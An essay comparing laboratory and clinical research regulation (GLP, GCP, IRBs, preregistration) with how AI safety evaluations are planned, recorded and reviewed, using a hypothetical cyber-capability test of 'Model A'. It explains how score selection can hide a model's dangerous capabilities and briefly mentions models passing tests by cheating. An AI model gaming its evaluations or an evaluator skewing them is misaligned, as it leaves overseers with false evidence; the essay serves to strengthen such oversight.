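# Independent protocol review, record-keeping and good-practice standards for AI safety evaluations

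## What regulated research requires and how AI safety evaluations are run

An AI safety evaluation is a study that tests an AI system for dangerous capabilities, harmful tendencies or weak safeguards. These studies are run by AI developers, government institutes and third-party evaluators (organisations outside the developer). Companies and governments use the results when deciding whether a model should be released and what protections it needs first.

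Makers of drugs, pesticides and industrial chemicals face a similar decision, and the law sets out how they must conduct their safety research. They must write a protocol, which is a study plan fixed before they collect the data. They must also keep the original data, have people outside the study team check the work, and store the records for years. People who test AI models have few such duties. The rules for laboratory safety studies are called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). They date from the 1970s, when American regulators discovered problems with how some of the studies submitted to them had been conducted.

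### Industrial Bio-Test and the rules that followed

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), of Northbrook, Illinois, tested chemicals on animals for companies that needed safety data. *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) reports that IBT carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of all tests by private US laboratories. Its largest customer, Monsanto, commissioned two-year animal studies of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) in 1969. These insulating and plasticising chemicals had been found in wildlife and human tissue around the world.

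The failures at IBT included squalid animal rooms, invented data and a conclusion changed at a client's request. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, described wild rats that roamed the animal rooms and chewed the feet of the caged ones. Dead animals rotted until their tissue was useless for pathology, and staff replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. Smith testified that Paul Wright, the head of the rat laboratory, made up numbers "out of his head" for the report where the body-weight records had gaps. In 1975, IBT's Joseph Calandra sent Monsanto a draft that described one PCB mixture as "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and Calandra made the change.

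Rosner and Markowitz have both served as expert witnesses in PCB lawsuits against Monsanto, and they draw on documents that litigation forced into the open, so a reader may want to discount their account of Monsanto's motives. The fraud itself does not rest on their word. A federal court in Chicago convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud in 1983. (Rosner and Markowitz date the convictions to August. The US Environmental Protection Agency, in a press release by EPA (1983), gives 21 October, and The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* supports the later date.)

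EPA had registered pesticides based on IBT's data, and many of those products then needed lengthy retesting. According to the Monitor, later tests at other laboratories showed the products in the criminal case to be safe. The conclusions drawn from the fabricated data were therefore not necessarily wrong, but regulators could not tell whether they were right without repeating the tests.

Meanwhile, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had inspected toxicology laboratories and found problems well beyond IBT. It proposed a GLP regulation in November 1976 and issued the final rule on 22 December 1978, effective 20 June 1979. The rule, FDA (1978), includes a procedure for disqualifying laboratories. FDA also considers documented compliance when deciding whether to accept safety data, so a laboratory that ignores GLP risks producing a study its client cannot use. EPA set matching standards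 for pesticides and toxic substances in 1983 and named IBT as the reason.

WHO's *Good laboratory practice training manual for the trainee* (2008) treats fraud as the smaller part of what inspectors found. It puts far more weight on bad management: untrained study directors, protocols that nobody followed, uncalibrated equipment, and raw data that no one could trace to a person or a date. How widespread these problems were is less clear. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984), a proposal to lighten the rule, concluded that the early problems had been the exception. Of the inspection reports FDA had evaluated since 1976, 72% showed few or no substantial deviations and 4% showed major ones. But laboratories knew by then that a rule was coming, so those figures are better evidence of how they behaved under inspection than of how they had behaved before it. Careless record-keeping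 would be reason enough for similar rules in AI, even without a case like IBT.

National rules soon threatened to hinder trade, since a company selling one pesticide in ten countries might have to repeat the same animal study for each. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, had experts draft common GLP principles and attached them to its *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981). If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to the OECD's Test Guidelines and GLP principles, every other member must accept the data for its own assessment. Governments keep the right to interpret the results themselves. Countries outside the OECD can join the arrangement. A 2019 estimate put the savings to governments and industry at more than 309 million euros a year.

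Mutual acceptance of test data depends on the OECD's more than 160 Test Guidelines, which standardise the methods, and on its GLP principles, revised in 1997, which standardise how a laboratory plans, performs, monitors, records, archives and reports its work. No comparable agreement obliges one government to accept another's AI safety evaluation. Copying GLP alone would not produce one, because two laboratories can keep flawless records of entirely different tests.

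### GLP, GCP and ethics review

Whether GLP applies to a study depends on the study's purpose. FDA told companies in *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings, Post Conference Report* (1979) that the rule applies to safety studies they intend to submit in support of a product, whether the study lasts two weeks or two years. The rule exempts exploratory work, including the "range-finding" studies that help a laboratory choose its doses, provided the laboratory labels it as such. The company must still submit the exempt studies with its application.

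A GLP study lets readers see who is responsible for it and how its results were recorded and checked. One named person, the study director, is responsible for the whole study. The numbers in the report can be traced to original records, and quality assurance staff who took no part in the study have compared the report with those records. Compliance does not guarantee honest reporting, although WHO says it does. In March 1991, more than a decade after the rule took effect, EPA announced that it was investigating Craven Laboratories of Austin, Texas, for allegedly falsifying pesticide data. Whether GLP studies are more reliable on average is a separate empirical question.

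GLP does not certify that a study addressed the right question. The WHO manual says the regulations do not deal with the scientific content of research or try to assess its value. FDA's *1981 Questions & Answers* (1981) instructs inspectors not to comment on the scientific merits of a protocol. In reply to a quality assurance worker concerned about auditing pathology findings without knowing any pathology, it says the unit need not "second-guess" the science. Reviewers at FDA headquarters make the scientific judgement. The drug system therefore checks whether a study was worth doing, but it does so outside GLP, and an AI regime that borrowed only GLP would lack that check.

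Good Clinical Practice (GCP) is the international standard for designing, running, recording and reporting trials on people. WHO's *Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Handbook* (2001) applies GLP to a drug's non-clinical safety tests and GCP to the human trials that follow, from the first tests of tolerance to any trials after the drug reaches the market. Compliance with GCP is meant to assure readers that the investigators protected their participants and that the trial's records support its results. It does not show that the drug works, and a trial can comply fully while comparing the drug with a poor alternative.

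An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human participants before it starts. Its main purpose is to protect the participants, and it weighs risks, benefits and consent. GCP requires approval from such a committee, which is probably why people confuse GCP with IRB review. But the approval comes before any results exist, so it doesn't show that they are reliable. American regulators also separate welfare from data quality in animal research. The Department of Agriculture inspects laboratories for humane care, and the FDA inspects them for the quality of the safety data.

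Most AI safety evaluations involve no human participants, so an IRB has nothing to review. The main exception is the uplift study, in which researchers give some volunteers access to a model and compare their progress on a dangerous task with that of volunteers without access. An IRB that approves such a study has considered the risks to the volunteers but has not established that the task resembles anything a real attacker would do.

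### An AI safety evaluation from question to score

In a hypothetical but typical case, a third-party evaluator wants to know whether a new model, Model A, can break into computer systems without human help. The developer gives the evaluator access through an API, an interface that lets the evaluator's software send text to the model and receive its replies.

Evaluators first need to define what "Model A" refers to. It has weights (the numbers that training produced), a system prompt that the developer places before every conversation, safety filters, and settings that control how random its replies are. If the developer changes any of these halfway through the study but keeps the name, the second half tests a different product, and evaluators cannot detect the change from the scores alone.

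The evaluator next picks the tasks, which are 50 "capture the flag" exercises. Each is a deliberately vulnerable computer with a secret string of text, the flag, hidden inside. A solver proves the break-in by submitting the flag. The choice of exercises strongly affects the result, since 50 easy ones and 50 hard ones will give very different scores. The evaluator may also be tempted to throw out an exercise as faulty after seeing how the model did on it.

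The team then works on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out what the model can do. With too little elicitation, a dangerous model looks harmless, much as a toxic substance does at too low a dose. Suppose the team gives the model a command line and tries five prompts, each once on all 50 tasks. Suppose also that the prompts are equally good and the model has a one-in-five chance of success on any attempt. Each prompt's score then has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. By chance alone, the highest of the five scores will average about 27% and the lowest about 13%. A developer eager to release the model has a reason to prefer the lowest score, and a reader who sees only that score cannot know that the team tried four other prompts.

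For the main test, the team settles on one prompt and makes ten attempts at each task, 500 runs in all. The software writes an evaluation log, the full record of the inputs, outputs, tool actions, settings and scores. Results tend to get lost at this stage, for example when a crashed run's replacement overwrites its file or the software cuts off long outputs to save space. If the developer passes on only a summary of the model's reasoning, the evaluator never receives the full reasoning.

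An automated grader, here a short program, compares each submitted string with the correct flag. It may mark a correct flag as a failure because of a stray full stop, or record a break-in when the model only found the flag in a file someone had left accessible. For tasks with no single right answer, evaluators often use a second AI model as the grader, and that model's version and instructions then become part of the method.

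Suppose the grader finds 100 successes in 500 runs, a score of 20%. If 50 runs crashed and the team leaves them out, the score is 22%. If the team counts a task as solved when any of its ten attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, assuming that attempts are independent and all tasks are equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which lowers that figure. The team can report any of these scores without falsifying the log. Each measures something slightly different, and the harm comes from choosing among them after seeing the results. Whoever edits the published summary then has the kind of choice that Monsanto's manager had in 1975, because "Model A usually fails" and "Model A can break into most of the test machines" could both describe these runs.

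The same example helps to keep four terms apart:

- Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and methods. A second team takes the 500 logs and the grading program and also arrives at 20%.
- Replicability means getting a consistent result from newly collected data. The second team runs the 50 tasks on Model A afresh and gets 19%.
- Research integrity is honest conduct and reporting, without fabrication, falsification or selective reporting. The evaluator who tried five prompts reports the scores of all five.
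- Construct validity concerns whether a test measures what its authors say it measures. Finding flags on practice machines may or may not show that Model A could get into a company network with people defending it.

Good records help most with reproducibility, and they make lapses of integrity harder to hide. They don't improve construct validity, so even a perfectly reproducible score can be a poor measure of what the evaluation is meant to test.

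### How far the GLP roles fit

Under GLP the sponsor is whoever commissions, supports or submits a study, and FDA holds the submitting company ultimately responsible for the study's quality, even when a contract laboratory did the work. OECD's *The Role and Responsibilities of the Sponsor* (1998) adds that the sponsor must actively help confirm compliance. A later OECD position paper addresses the opposite risk, describing ways a sponsor could influence a study's outcome and steps a laboratory can take to maintain confidence in the study director's independence.

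In AI, the developer is the closest equivalent to a sponsor, but it often builds the model, tests it and decides whether to release it. When outsiders take part in testing, the developer sets the terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI would bring in staff from four outside organisations as "embedded assessors", after its chief executive had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Many safety researchers said the pilot looked much more restrictive than that.

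The rules on test items are harder to apply to AI evaluations. The OECD principles call for a way to verify the identity of a substance supplied by the sponsor, and they require the laboratory to keep a sample of each batch except in short-term studies. The FDA justified reserve samples as an independent check on what the animals actually received. An evaluator who accesses a model through an API has no such sample to check later.

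The requirements for raw data and archives are easier to apply to AI evaluations, because regulated laboratories have also gone digital. In 1981 the FDA told laboratories that a computer printout of figures copied from data sheets was not raw data. By the same reasoning, a spreadsheet of AI scores is not raw data. In guidance posted in August 2026, the OECD expects laboratories that use databases to be able to reconstruct every step between raw and processed data. For electronic archives, it expects a designated archivist and records that nobody can alter or delete without detection.

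| GLP role or object | Nearest AI counterpart | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor: commissions, supports or submits the study | The developer, or a government that orders a test | The developer may also run the test and decide on release, with no regulator waiting for a submission |
| Study director: the one person who answers for the study and signs its report | The lead evaluator | Often nobody signs for the whole study, and the developer's staff may control the access and settings on which it depends |
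| Test item: the substance under test, with a batch number and usually a retained sample | The exact model: weights, system prompt, filters and settings | The developer can change it under the same name; an outside evaluator usually holds no copy; results also depend on elicitation |
| Raw data: the original records of the study | The evaluation log | The log may lack the model's full reasoning and the developer's server records; it also mixes original outputs with the grader's scores, which are derived data |
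| Archive: a controlled, indexed store for records and samples | A locked store of logs, code and model weights | Logs and code are easy to keep, but the weights normally stay with the developer, who may retire the model |

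## Writing the protocol before testing, and handling changes to it

Under GLP, a study officially begins on the day the study director signs its protocol. FDA's *Protocol and Conduct* compares the FDA, EPA and OECD rules, which ask for nearly the same protocol contents. The FDA lists twelve items to include "as applicable". The EPA and OECD add the proposed start and end dates and the reason for choosing the test system, GLP's term for the animals or other material that receive the substance. The OECD also asks for a reference to the test guideline the laboratory will follow, and has quality assurance staff check the protocol.

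Almost every item has a counterpart in an AI evaluation. The table lists these counterparts for the hypothetical test of whether Model A can break into computer systems.

| A GLP study plan states | The plan for Model A would state |
|---|---|
| Title and purpose | The question, and the release decision that depends on the answer |
| Test and control items, by name or code | The exact version of Model A with its system prompt and filters, and an older model to run on the same exercises |
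| Sponsor and testing facility | The developer and the evaluator |
| Test system: species, strain, source, number | The 50 exercises, their origin, and the software on each target machine |
| Design, including control of bias | Which exercises the team may use for tuning, and who may see the rest |
| Diet and solvents, with limits on contaminants | Tools and internet access, and what the team will do about exercises with published solutions |
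| Dose, route and frequency | Attempts per exercise, and limits on time and text |
| Type and frequency of measurements | The grading program, and how often staff check its verdicts by hand |
| Statistical methods | The success rule, the treatment of crashed runs, and the method for the margin of error |
| Records to keep, dated signatures | The logs, and the lead evaluator's signature |

The row on diet has a reasonable parallel in AI evaluations. The FDA wants limits on contaminants in the diet that could interfere with the study, and an exercise whose solution appeared in the model's training data interferes in much the same way.

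Writing all this out for every new model would be tedious. Under GLP, the OECD lets a laboratory keep one general study plan for short-term studies that use routine techniques, and add a supplement for each study. An evaluator who runs the same tests on every release could do the same, with a supplement of a page or two per model.

### Two templates for registering an AI evaluation

A GLP protocol stays with the laboratory and its sponsor, and the threat of inspection discourages anyone from rewriting it later. Most AI evaluators are not inspected, but they can get some of the same protection from preregistration, which means depositing a dated protocol where nobody can change it unnoticed.

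*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase procedure for writing the protocol before testing. Two of the researchers work at the European Commission's AI Office.

1. Goals and objectives: why the evaluators want the test, which system they will examine, what would count as success, and what resources and risks they foresee.
2. Evaluation design: which methods exist, which one they chose and why, and how they will analyse the data.
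3. Project plan: a timeline and a list of outputs, which they circulate for comment. At step 3.2 they deposit everything written so far in a time-stamped repository.
4. Data collection: set-up and pilot tests, then the full run, then cleaning the data.
5. Data analysis: a first look at the data, the planned analysis, and checks on its assumptions.
6. Conclusions and review: at step 6.4 they deposit a final report next to the original plan and explain every departure from it.

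The registration at step 3.2 can be public or private. Private registration matters for safety work because a public list of test items would help a developer train on them, and a detailed plan for a weapons-related test might help an attacker. But Carro and colleagues point out that public registration discourages covert "post-registration", in which an evaluator secretly finishes a study and then registers a plan for it. If a commenter asks for even a small change in method, the evaluator will struggle to make it because the study is already done.

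PREP-Eval is lenient about changes to the protocol. Evaluators adjust the protocol after pilots (step 4.1), then explore the data and adjust the analysis plan before running the planned analysis (step 5.1). A team could apparently look at its results, switch to an analysis that gave more favourable ones and still comply, as long as the final report explained the switch. Requiring teams to report the original analysis alongside the new one would mostly fix this. There is also no evidence yet on whether the procedure improves evaluations. Carro, Burnell and colleagues' *PREP-Eval v1.0* lists six worked cases, including finding prompts that make GPT-3 state falsehoods and choosing between two face-recognition systems. Five apply the procedure to studies that other people had already completed, and the sixth is hypothetical.

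*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a narrower and stricter template for experiments that put AI agents through economic games, moral dilemmas and similar tasks from behavioural science. Researchers register the exact model version, the settings that control randomness, the limits on text and retries, and every prompt word for word. They also register the main outcome, the statistical test, and how they will treat refusals and garbled replies. If a second model grades the answers, they register its version and instructions too. Finally, they sign a statement that data collection has not begun.

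The two templates place piloting at different stages. PREP-Eval puts pilots after registration and calls for a record of what changed. Vaccaro has researchers pilot first, then disclose in the registration how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. The registration therefore contains the final prompt under Vaccaro's order, while under PREP-Eval's a prompt chosen during the pilots appears only in the record of changes. The drawback of piloting first is that researchers search for the prompt before they have committed to anything.

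To show how much freedom researchers have in designing and analysing a test, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull later estimates towards it. The test covered all 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could have picked combinations showing human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect. Some of that spread must be real, since near and far anchors are different treatments and the nine models may well differ. The test shows that researchers could report results selectively, but not how often they do.

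Vaccaro also answers several objections. Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the problem, because the expense of recruiting people used to limit how many versions a researcher could try. Others point out that anyone can rerun published code, but the code reproduces only the version the researcher kept. Outsiders also usually cannot rerun tests where the stakes are highest, because they lack access to models before release. It is harder to answer the objection that a dishonest researcher can try different versions first and register afterwards. Disclosing the pilot history helps only if the history is true, though a false one would at least be on record.

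### Elicitation and the luck of the best score

A toxicologist can specify a dose in the plan because an earlier range-finding study, which is exempt from GLP, has already indicated a suitable one. Evaluators seldom have similar results to draw on when they plan elicitation, so they try some settings, look at the results and try again. A plan that banned this would make dangerous models look safe.

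The trouble comes from reporting a score on the same items that guided the search. Suppose an evaluator tries ten settings on 100 items, and every setting has a true success rate of 20%. Each observed score has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If the ten scores are independent, the highest will lie on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, and the lowest as far below it:

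- best score: 20% + 1.54 × 4 ≈ 26%
- worst score: 20% − 1.54 × 4 ≈ 14%

As with the five prompts tried on Model A, the whole gap was due to chance. Reporting the best score makes the model look about 30% more capable than it is, and reporting the worst makes it look about 30% less capable. The effect on a decision can be even larger. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring 25% or more, a single setting would reach that threshold by chance about 13% of the time, while the best of ten settings would reach it about 75% of the time.

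Assuming the scores are independent makes this case somewhat pessimistic. When all ten settings are tested on the same items, an item that is very hard under one setting tends to be hard under the others, so the scores move together and selecting among them raises the result less.

The remedy is to choose the setting on one group of items and report its score on another. A setting's score on the tuning items is its true rate plus some luck, so picking the highest score tends to pick good luck along with any real advantage. Luck on the fresh items does not depend on the choice, so it averages out to zero. The chosen setting in the example would score 20% on average, whether the evaluator had wanted a high number or a low one. If one setting truly reached 30%, tuning would usually find it and it would score about 30% on the fresh items, so on average the method does not lower the result of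 honest elicitation.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guidance of July 2026 applies this idea to test items. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It asks evaluators to divide their items into three sets with no overlap:

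- An exploratory set of about two to five items, for trying things by hand and reading what the model does.
- A tuning set of 70% to 80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set of 20% to 30%, which nobody looks at during tuning and which supplies the reported result.

The guidance calls tuning on the reporting items one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It also asks evaluators to record what they changed in each iteration, why, and how the results moved, and to list the settings they discarded.

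A small final set gives an imprecise result, however. With 100 items and a 75/25 split, the standard error on the final 25 items is 8 points, so a true rate of 20% will often come out anywhere between 12% and 28%. The typical error is then slightly larger than that of reporting the best of ten on all 100 items, which is between 6 and 7 points. But nobody can steer the error on the final set, and an ordinary confidence interval describes it correctly, neither of which is true of the best of ten. To get back to a standard error of 4 points, the evaluator needs 100 final items, which means 400 items under the same split. The network says in a footnote that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. Model A's 50 exercises would leave only about 12 for the final test. Running each one many times would average out the model's randomness, but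 it would not help if the 12 happened to be unusually easy.

(Strictly, the Model A test falls outside this guidance. It covers automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and refers readers elsewhere for AI agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them too.)

A held-out set corrects for luck but not for a weak search for prompts. An evaluator who wants a low score can try ten poor prompts, or pick the worst of ten that truly differ, and the score on the held-out set will be low. The held-out set also fails if the team runs it three times and keeps the result it likes.

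The best arrangement is probably to register twice. Before tuning, the team would commit to how much effort it will spend, what kinds of settings it will try and how it will choose among them. After tuning, it would register the chosen setting word for word and only then open the final set, once. Vaccaro's template already allows staged designs if researchers write the decision rules beforehand. In one of its examples, researchers add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and use harder items if it is above 90%.

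The network's guidance also calls preregistration best practice, but in a weaker sense. Evaluators document, review and approve the experiments, along with draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model. This is a good safeguard against fooling themselves, but they deposit nothing with an outside party, so a sceptical reader has to take the date on trust.

### Amendments, deviations and frozen files

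The revised GLP principles (OECD, 1998) define an amendment as an intended change to the study plan after the study has begun, and a deviation as an unintended departure from the plan. The study director justifies, signs and dates each amendment and keeps it with the plan. For a deviation, the director describes and explains what happened and files the account with the raw data. The director must also assess the deviation's effect on the quality and integrity of the study, and correct the problem if necessary.

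If the team testing Model A decides halfway through that the time limit is too short and doubles it for the remaining exercises, that change is an amendment. If the developer's server cuts off long replies for an afternoon and spoils 40 runs, that is a deviation, and the lead evaluator has to decide whether to repeat them. The difference matters because people choose amendments, sometimes with a result in mind, whereas most deviations are unplanned. Repeating the spoiled runs only if the score looks wrong would also let the result someone expects or wants influence the score.

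GLP does not forbid amending a plan after seeing results, but it requires a reason and a date for the amendment. The reader has to compare that date with the dates of the experiment to judge whether the team had seen results before making the change. An AI team can see results within minutes of a run, so the date alone may not show this. Each entry in the team's change record should also list the results it had seen by then.

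The hardest changes to judge are corrections made after the final set is open. If the grading program has marked correct answers as failures because of a stray full stop, the team has to fix it. But the corrections will bias the score if the team looks for errors only among the failures, which can only raise it, or only among the successes, which can only lower it. The network's guidance recommends reading transcripts, particularly those of failed runs and odd outputs, and separately recommends scanning for passes that models obtained by cheating. A protocol can make the checking fair by stating in advance how many successes and how many failures the staff will read.

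Two papers from 2026 show how teams can enforce a plan with software. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that operate office software while the information in it changes, for example when a clinic appointment moves to another location. Before each block of tests, they fixed the tasks, scoring rules, statistical analysis and template wording for interpreting the results. They then computed a hash for the frozen files, a short code that changes if a single character is altered. The list of frozen items covered 29 file paths in the project's code repository, along with the software images, the task generator and the name of the requested model. The program that launched the tests would not run if anything no longer matched the list.

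The team also decided in advance which runs would count. If the model's provider failed to deliver the promised input, the team could replace the run, with at most two replacements per condition and six per block. If an agent used up its allowed actions, the run counted as a failure. Rules like these prevent a team from dismissing every bad result as a server fault.

The freeze visibly affected what they reported. Claude Sonnet 5 approved 1 of 10 insurance claims correctly without a reminder of the current policy, and 9 of 10 when the policy appeared again. The difference was significant in the registered test (p = 0.008) but not after a correction for all twelve tests in the paper. Kadu and colleagues chose that correction only after seeing the insurance results, and they label it retrospective. Another block had completed 21 of its 51 planned runs by the registered cut-off, and they drew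 no conclusion from it. The freeze is weakest for the model itself, because an outsider can fix the name it uses to request a model but not the weights the provider runs under that name.

*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) examines how scoring choices reorder language-processing systems, so it is an audit of evaluation methods and not a safety test. Lu, Zhu and Li froze and hashed their plan at 14:59 on 3 October 2026 and made the first entry in a ledger of amendments two minutes later. The ledger eventually held 147 amendments, each with a time stamp and a one-line summary. They kept failed predictions in the paper. They admit that the freeze locked the analysis but not the data, since one of their three main comparisons used existing results and another drew on training runs from two weeks before the freeze.

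That second comparison also shows how a registered plan can fail because it is vague. One clause named a particular statistic over 15 random seeds, but another section pointed to a different measure, which Lu and colleagues used in their test, over three training runs. They downgraded the finding to preliminary. To their credit, a reader can reconstruct all of this from the ledger, but few readers will work through its 147 entries. A ledger of that size should start with a short list of the changes that could have affected a conclusion.

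Hashing could also help evaluators who must keep their plans secret. They can publish the fingerprint on the day they finish the plan and later show the plan to a regulator, who can check that the two match. A match proves that the plan existed on that date, but not that it was the only one. A team could publish fingerprints of five plans and reveal whichever suited the results. A register that numbers every deposit under the evaluator's name would expose this.

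### Evidence that registration changes results

Probability theory justifies using a held-out set, so no field trial is needed. Whether registration makes researchers report more honestly has to be tested empirically, and nearly all the evidence comes from outside AI.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure a trial is designed to test. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. All 25 later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

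Kaplan and Irvin suspect that the earlier investigators measured many outcomes and promoted whichever came out well. They found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which the investigators might once have presented as the main result. Tougher comparisons do not explain the drop in positive results, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. The drop also appears among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables whose primary outcome was death or a clinical event such as a stroke, where 7 of 14 earlier trials showed a benefit, against 1 of 21 later ones. It is therefore not explained by the earlier trials' more frequent use of outcomes like blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival.

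Even so, the comparison cannot show that registration was the cause. The registered trials are exactly the later ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible, including better routine care that left less room for new drugs to improve outcomes. ClinicalTrials.gov also opened only in 2000, and by the start dates in the paper, 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before then. Those 18 registered before publication but cannot have registered there before they started, so a public commitment made before the first patient enrolled cannot explain their results.

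Registration does not stop people from switching outcomes, but it lets others detect the switches if they check. The COMPare project compared 67 trials published in five leading medical journals between October 2015 and January 2016 with their registry entries or protocols. According to the summary in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the published papers omitted 354 prespecified outcomes and added 357 undeclared new ones, or about five of each per trial. Those totals mix primary and secondary outcomes, so many of the switches may have been minor. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, classed 58 of the trials as misreported and tried to publish a correction letter on each. All five journals had endorsed reporting standards meant to prevent outcome switching.

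The amount of detail in a registration appears to matter more than whether a study is registered at all. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examines 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one reaches statistical significance, and it tends to leave a surplus of results just past the threshold. In the working-paper version, Brodeur and Cook report no meaningful difference between registered and unregistered studies overall, but significantly less p-hacking in registered studies with a complete analysis plan. The published paper adds that many registrations contain no such plan, or too little detail to constrain the researchers. Because economists chose for themselves whether to write a full plan, those who did may also be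 more careful in other ways, and the difference may be due to that care rather than to the plans.

The psychology paper that seemed to offer the strongest support for preregistration was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 and retracted in September 2024. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, by Protzko and colleagues, described four laboratories that each produced new findings using large samples, preregistration and open materials, and then tested one another's. About 86% of the replications succeeded, far more than in earlier projects, and the paper credited the rigorous methods. The editors' reasons for retracting it included a false statement that all the analyses had been preregistered, when those behind the title's claim had not. The editors also found that the team had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the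 data, misstated what the project was originally designed to test, and reported it incompletely. The team accepted that the statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed other criticisms. Critics could establish what the team had originally planned because earlier plans were on file.

Even with perfect paperwork, the study could not have settled the causal question, because it had no comparison group of laboratories working without the rigorous methods. To attribute a difference to preregistration, researchers would need to assign it at random among comparable studies. A weaker option is to follow journals or funders that made preregistration compulsory at different times and compare them with others that had not yet done so. None of these four projects did either. COMPare did not need to, because counting switched outcomes is enough to show that switching still happens in registered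 trials.

The medical evidence also concerns a bias in one direction, towards finding that treatments work. In AI, the same weakness could distort results either way, because a developer may prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability test, while an outside group that wants attention may prefer a high one. However, a randomised test of registration would be far easier to run in AI than in medicine. An institute could give a dozen teams the same model and tuning items, require a randomly chosen half of the teams to register their plans, and compare every team's reported score with the model's performance on a large set of items that no team had seen. In the meantime, any evaluator who splits the items into a tuning set and a final set can publish the chosen setting's score on both. Over several evaluations, the average gap between the two scores would show how much selection had inflated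 or deflated the results.

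## Independent review of the protocol before testing starts

A team can register its protocol, follow it exactly and still learn very little because the plan was poor. Registration doesn't prevent a team from planning too few exercises, half-hearted elicitation or tasks unlike anything a real attacker would attempt. Someone outside the team has to notice these faults, preferably before testing starts, when they are easy to fix. In medicine, several kinds of committee review protocols in advance, and the institutional review board (IRB) is the one most researchers know.

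### How an IRB works

American IRBs follow the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human participants. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires each board to have at least five members. They must include at least one member whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and one who has no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may give the board information about it but may not help review it. The board may invite outside specialists, but they cannot vote.

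The board reviews riskier studies more closely. Some research is exempt, including many anonymous surveys. The chair or one experienced member can carry out an expedited review of listed types of minimal-risk study and of minor changes to approved studies. This reviewer can approve the study or ask for changes but cannot refuse it. Other studies go to a meeting of the full board. A majority of members, including a non-scientist, must be present, and a majority of those present must vote in favour.

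The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the investigator reply. After approval, researchers need the board's agreement before changing anything, unless a participant is in immediate danger. Studies that went to the full board are reviewed again at least once a year until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains, and the board can suspend its approval in the meantime.

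IRBs consider research quality mainly as it affects risk. The Common Rule requires procedures "consistent with sound research design" and risks that are reasonable given the importance of the knowledge. A trial too small to answer its question exposes people to risk needlessly. But HHS tells boards not to weigh the possible long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn. So an IRB reviewing an uplift study, in which volunteers try a dangerous task with or without a model's help, does not consider whether a government will misread the result.

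Many institutions leave scientific review to a separate committee. Cancer centres designated by the US National Cancer Institute must have one. The committee judges each trial's merit and priority, and can close trials that recruit too few patients to produce an answer.

While a trial is running, a data monitoring committee sees the results for each treatment group, but the investigators remain blind to them. The committee's members are usually doctors and statisticians from outside the study team. They can advise the sponsor to stop the trial if the treatment is doing harm, has clearly worked or has no realistic chance of working. The sponsor formally makes the decision, but ignoring such advice would be hard to defend. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative stopped its trial of oestrogen plus progestin about three years early on its committee's advice, after breast cancers passed a limit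 set in advance.

These committees set their limits beforehand because checking the data repeatedly makes false positives more likely. If a treatment does nothing and the committee tests the growing data five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 14%. An AI team runs the same risk if it watches a score as results come in and stops when the score looks good. A stopping rule in the protocol is enough for most model-only tests, which have no participants to protect and may finish within a day. The case for an outside monitor is stronger when the model under test could reach real computer systems, and the monitor should be able to halt the run immediately.

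### When an AI safety study needs an IRB

The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, by dealing with that person or from identifiable private records. Running Model A against 50 practice machines involves no human subjects. Someone paid to grade Model A's answers supplies information about the model, so on a literal reading the grader is not a subject either. The graders would be subjects if the team also studied how tiredness causes them to make mistakes.

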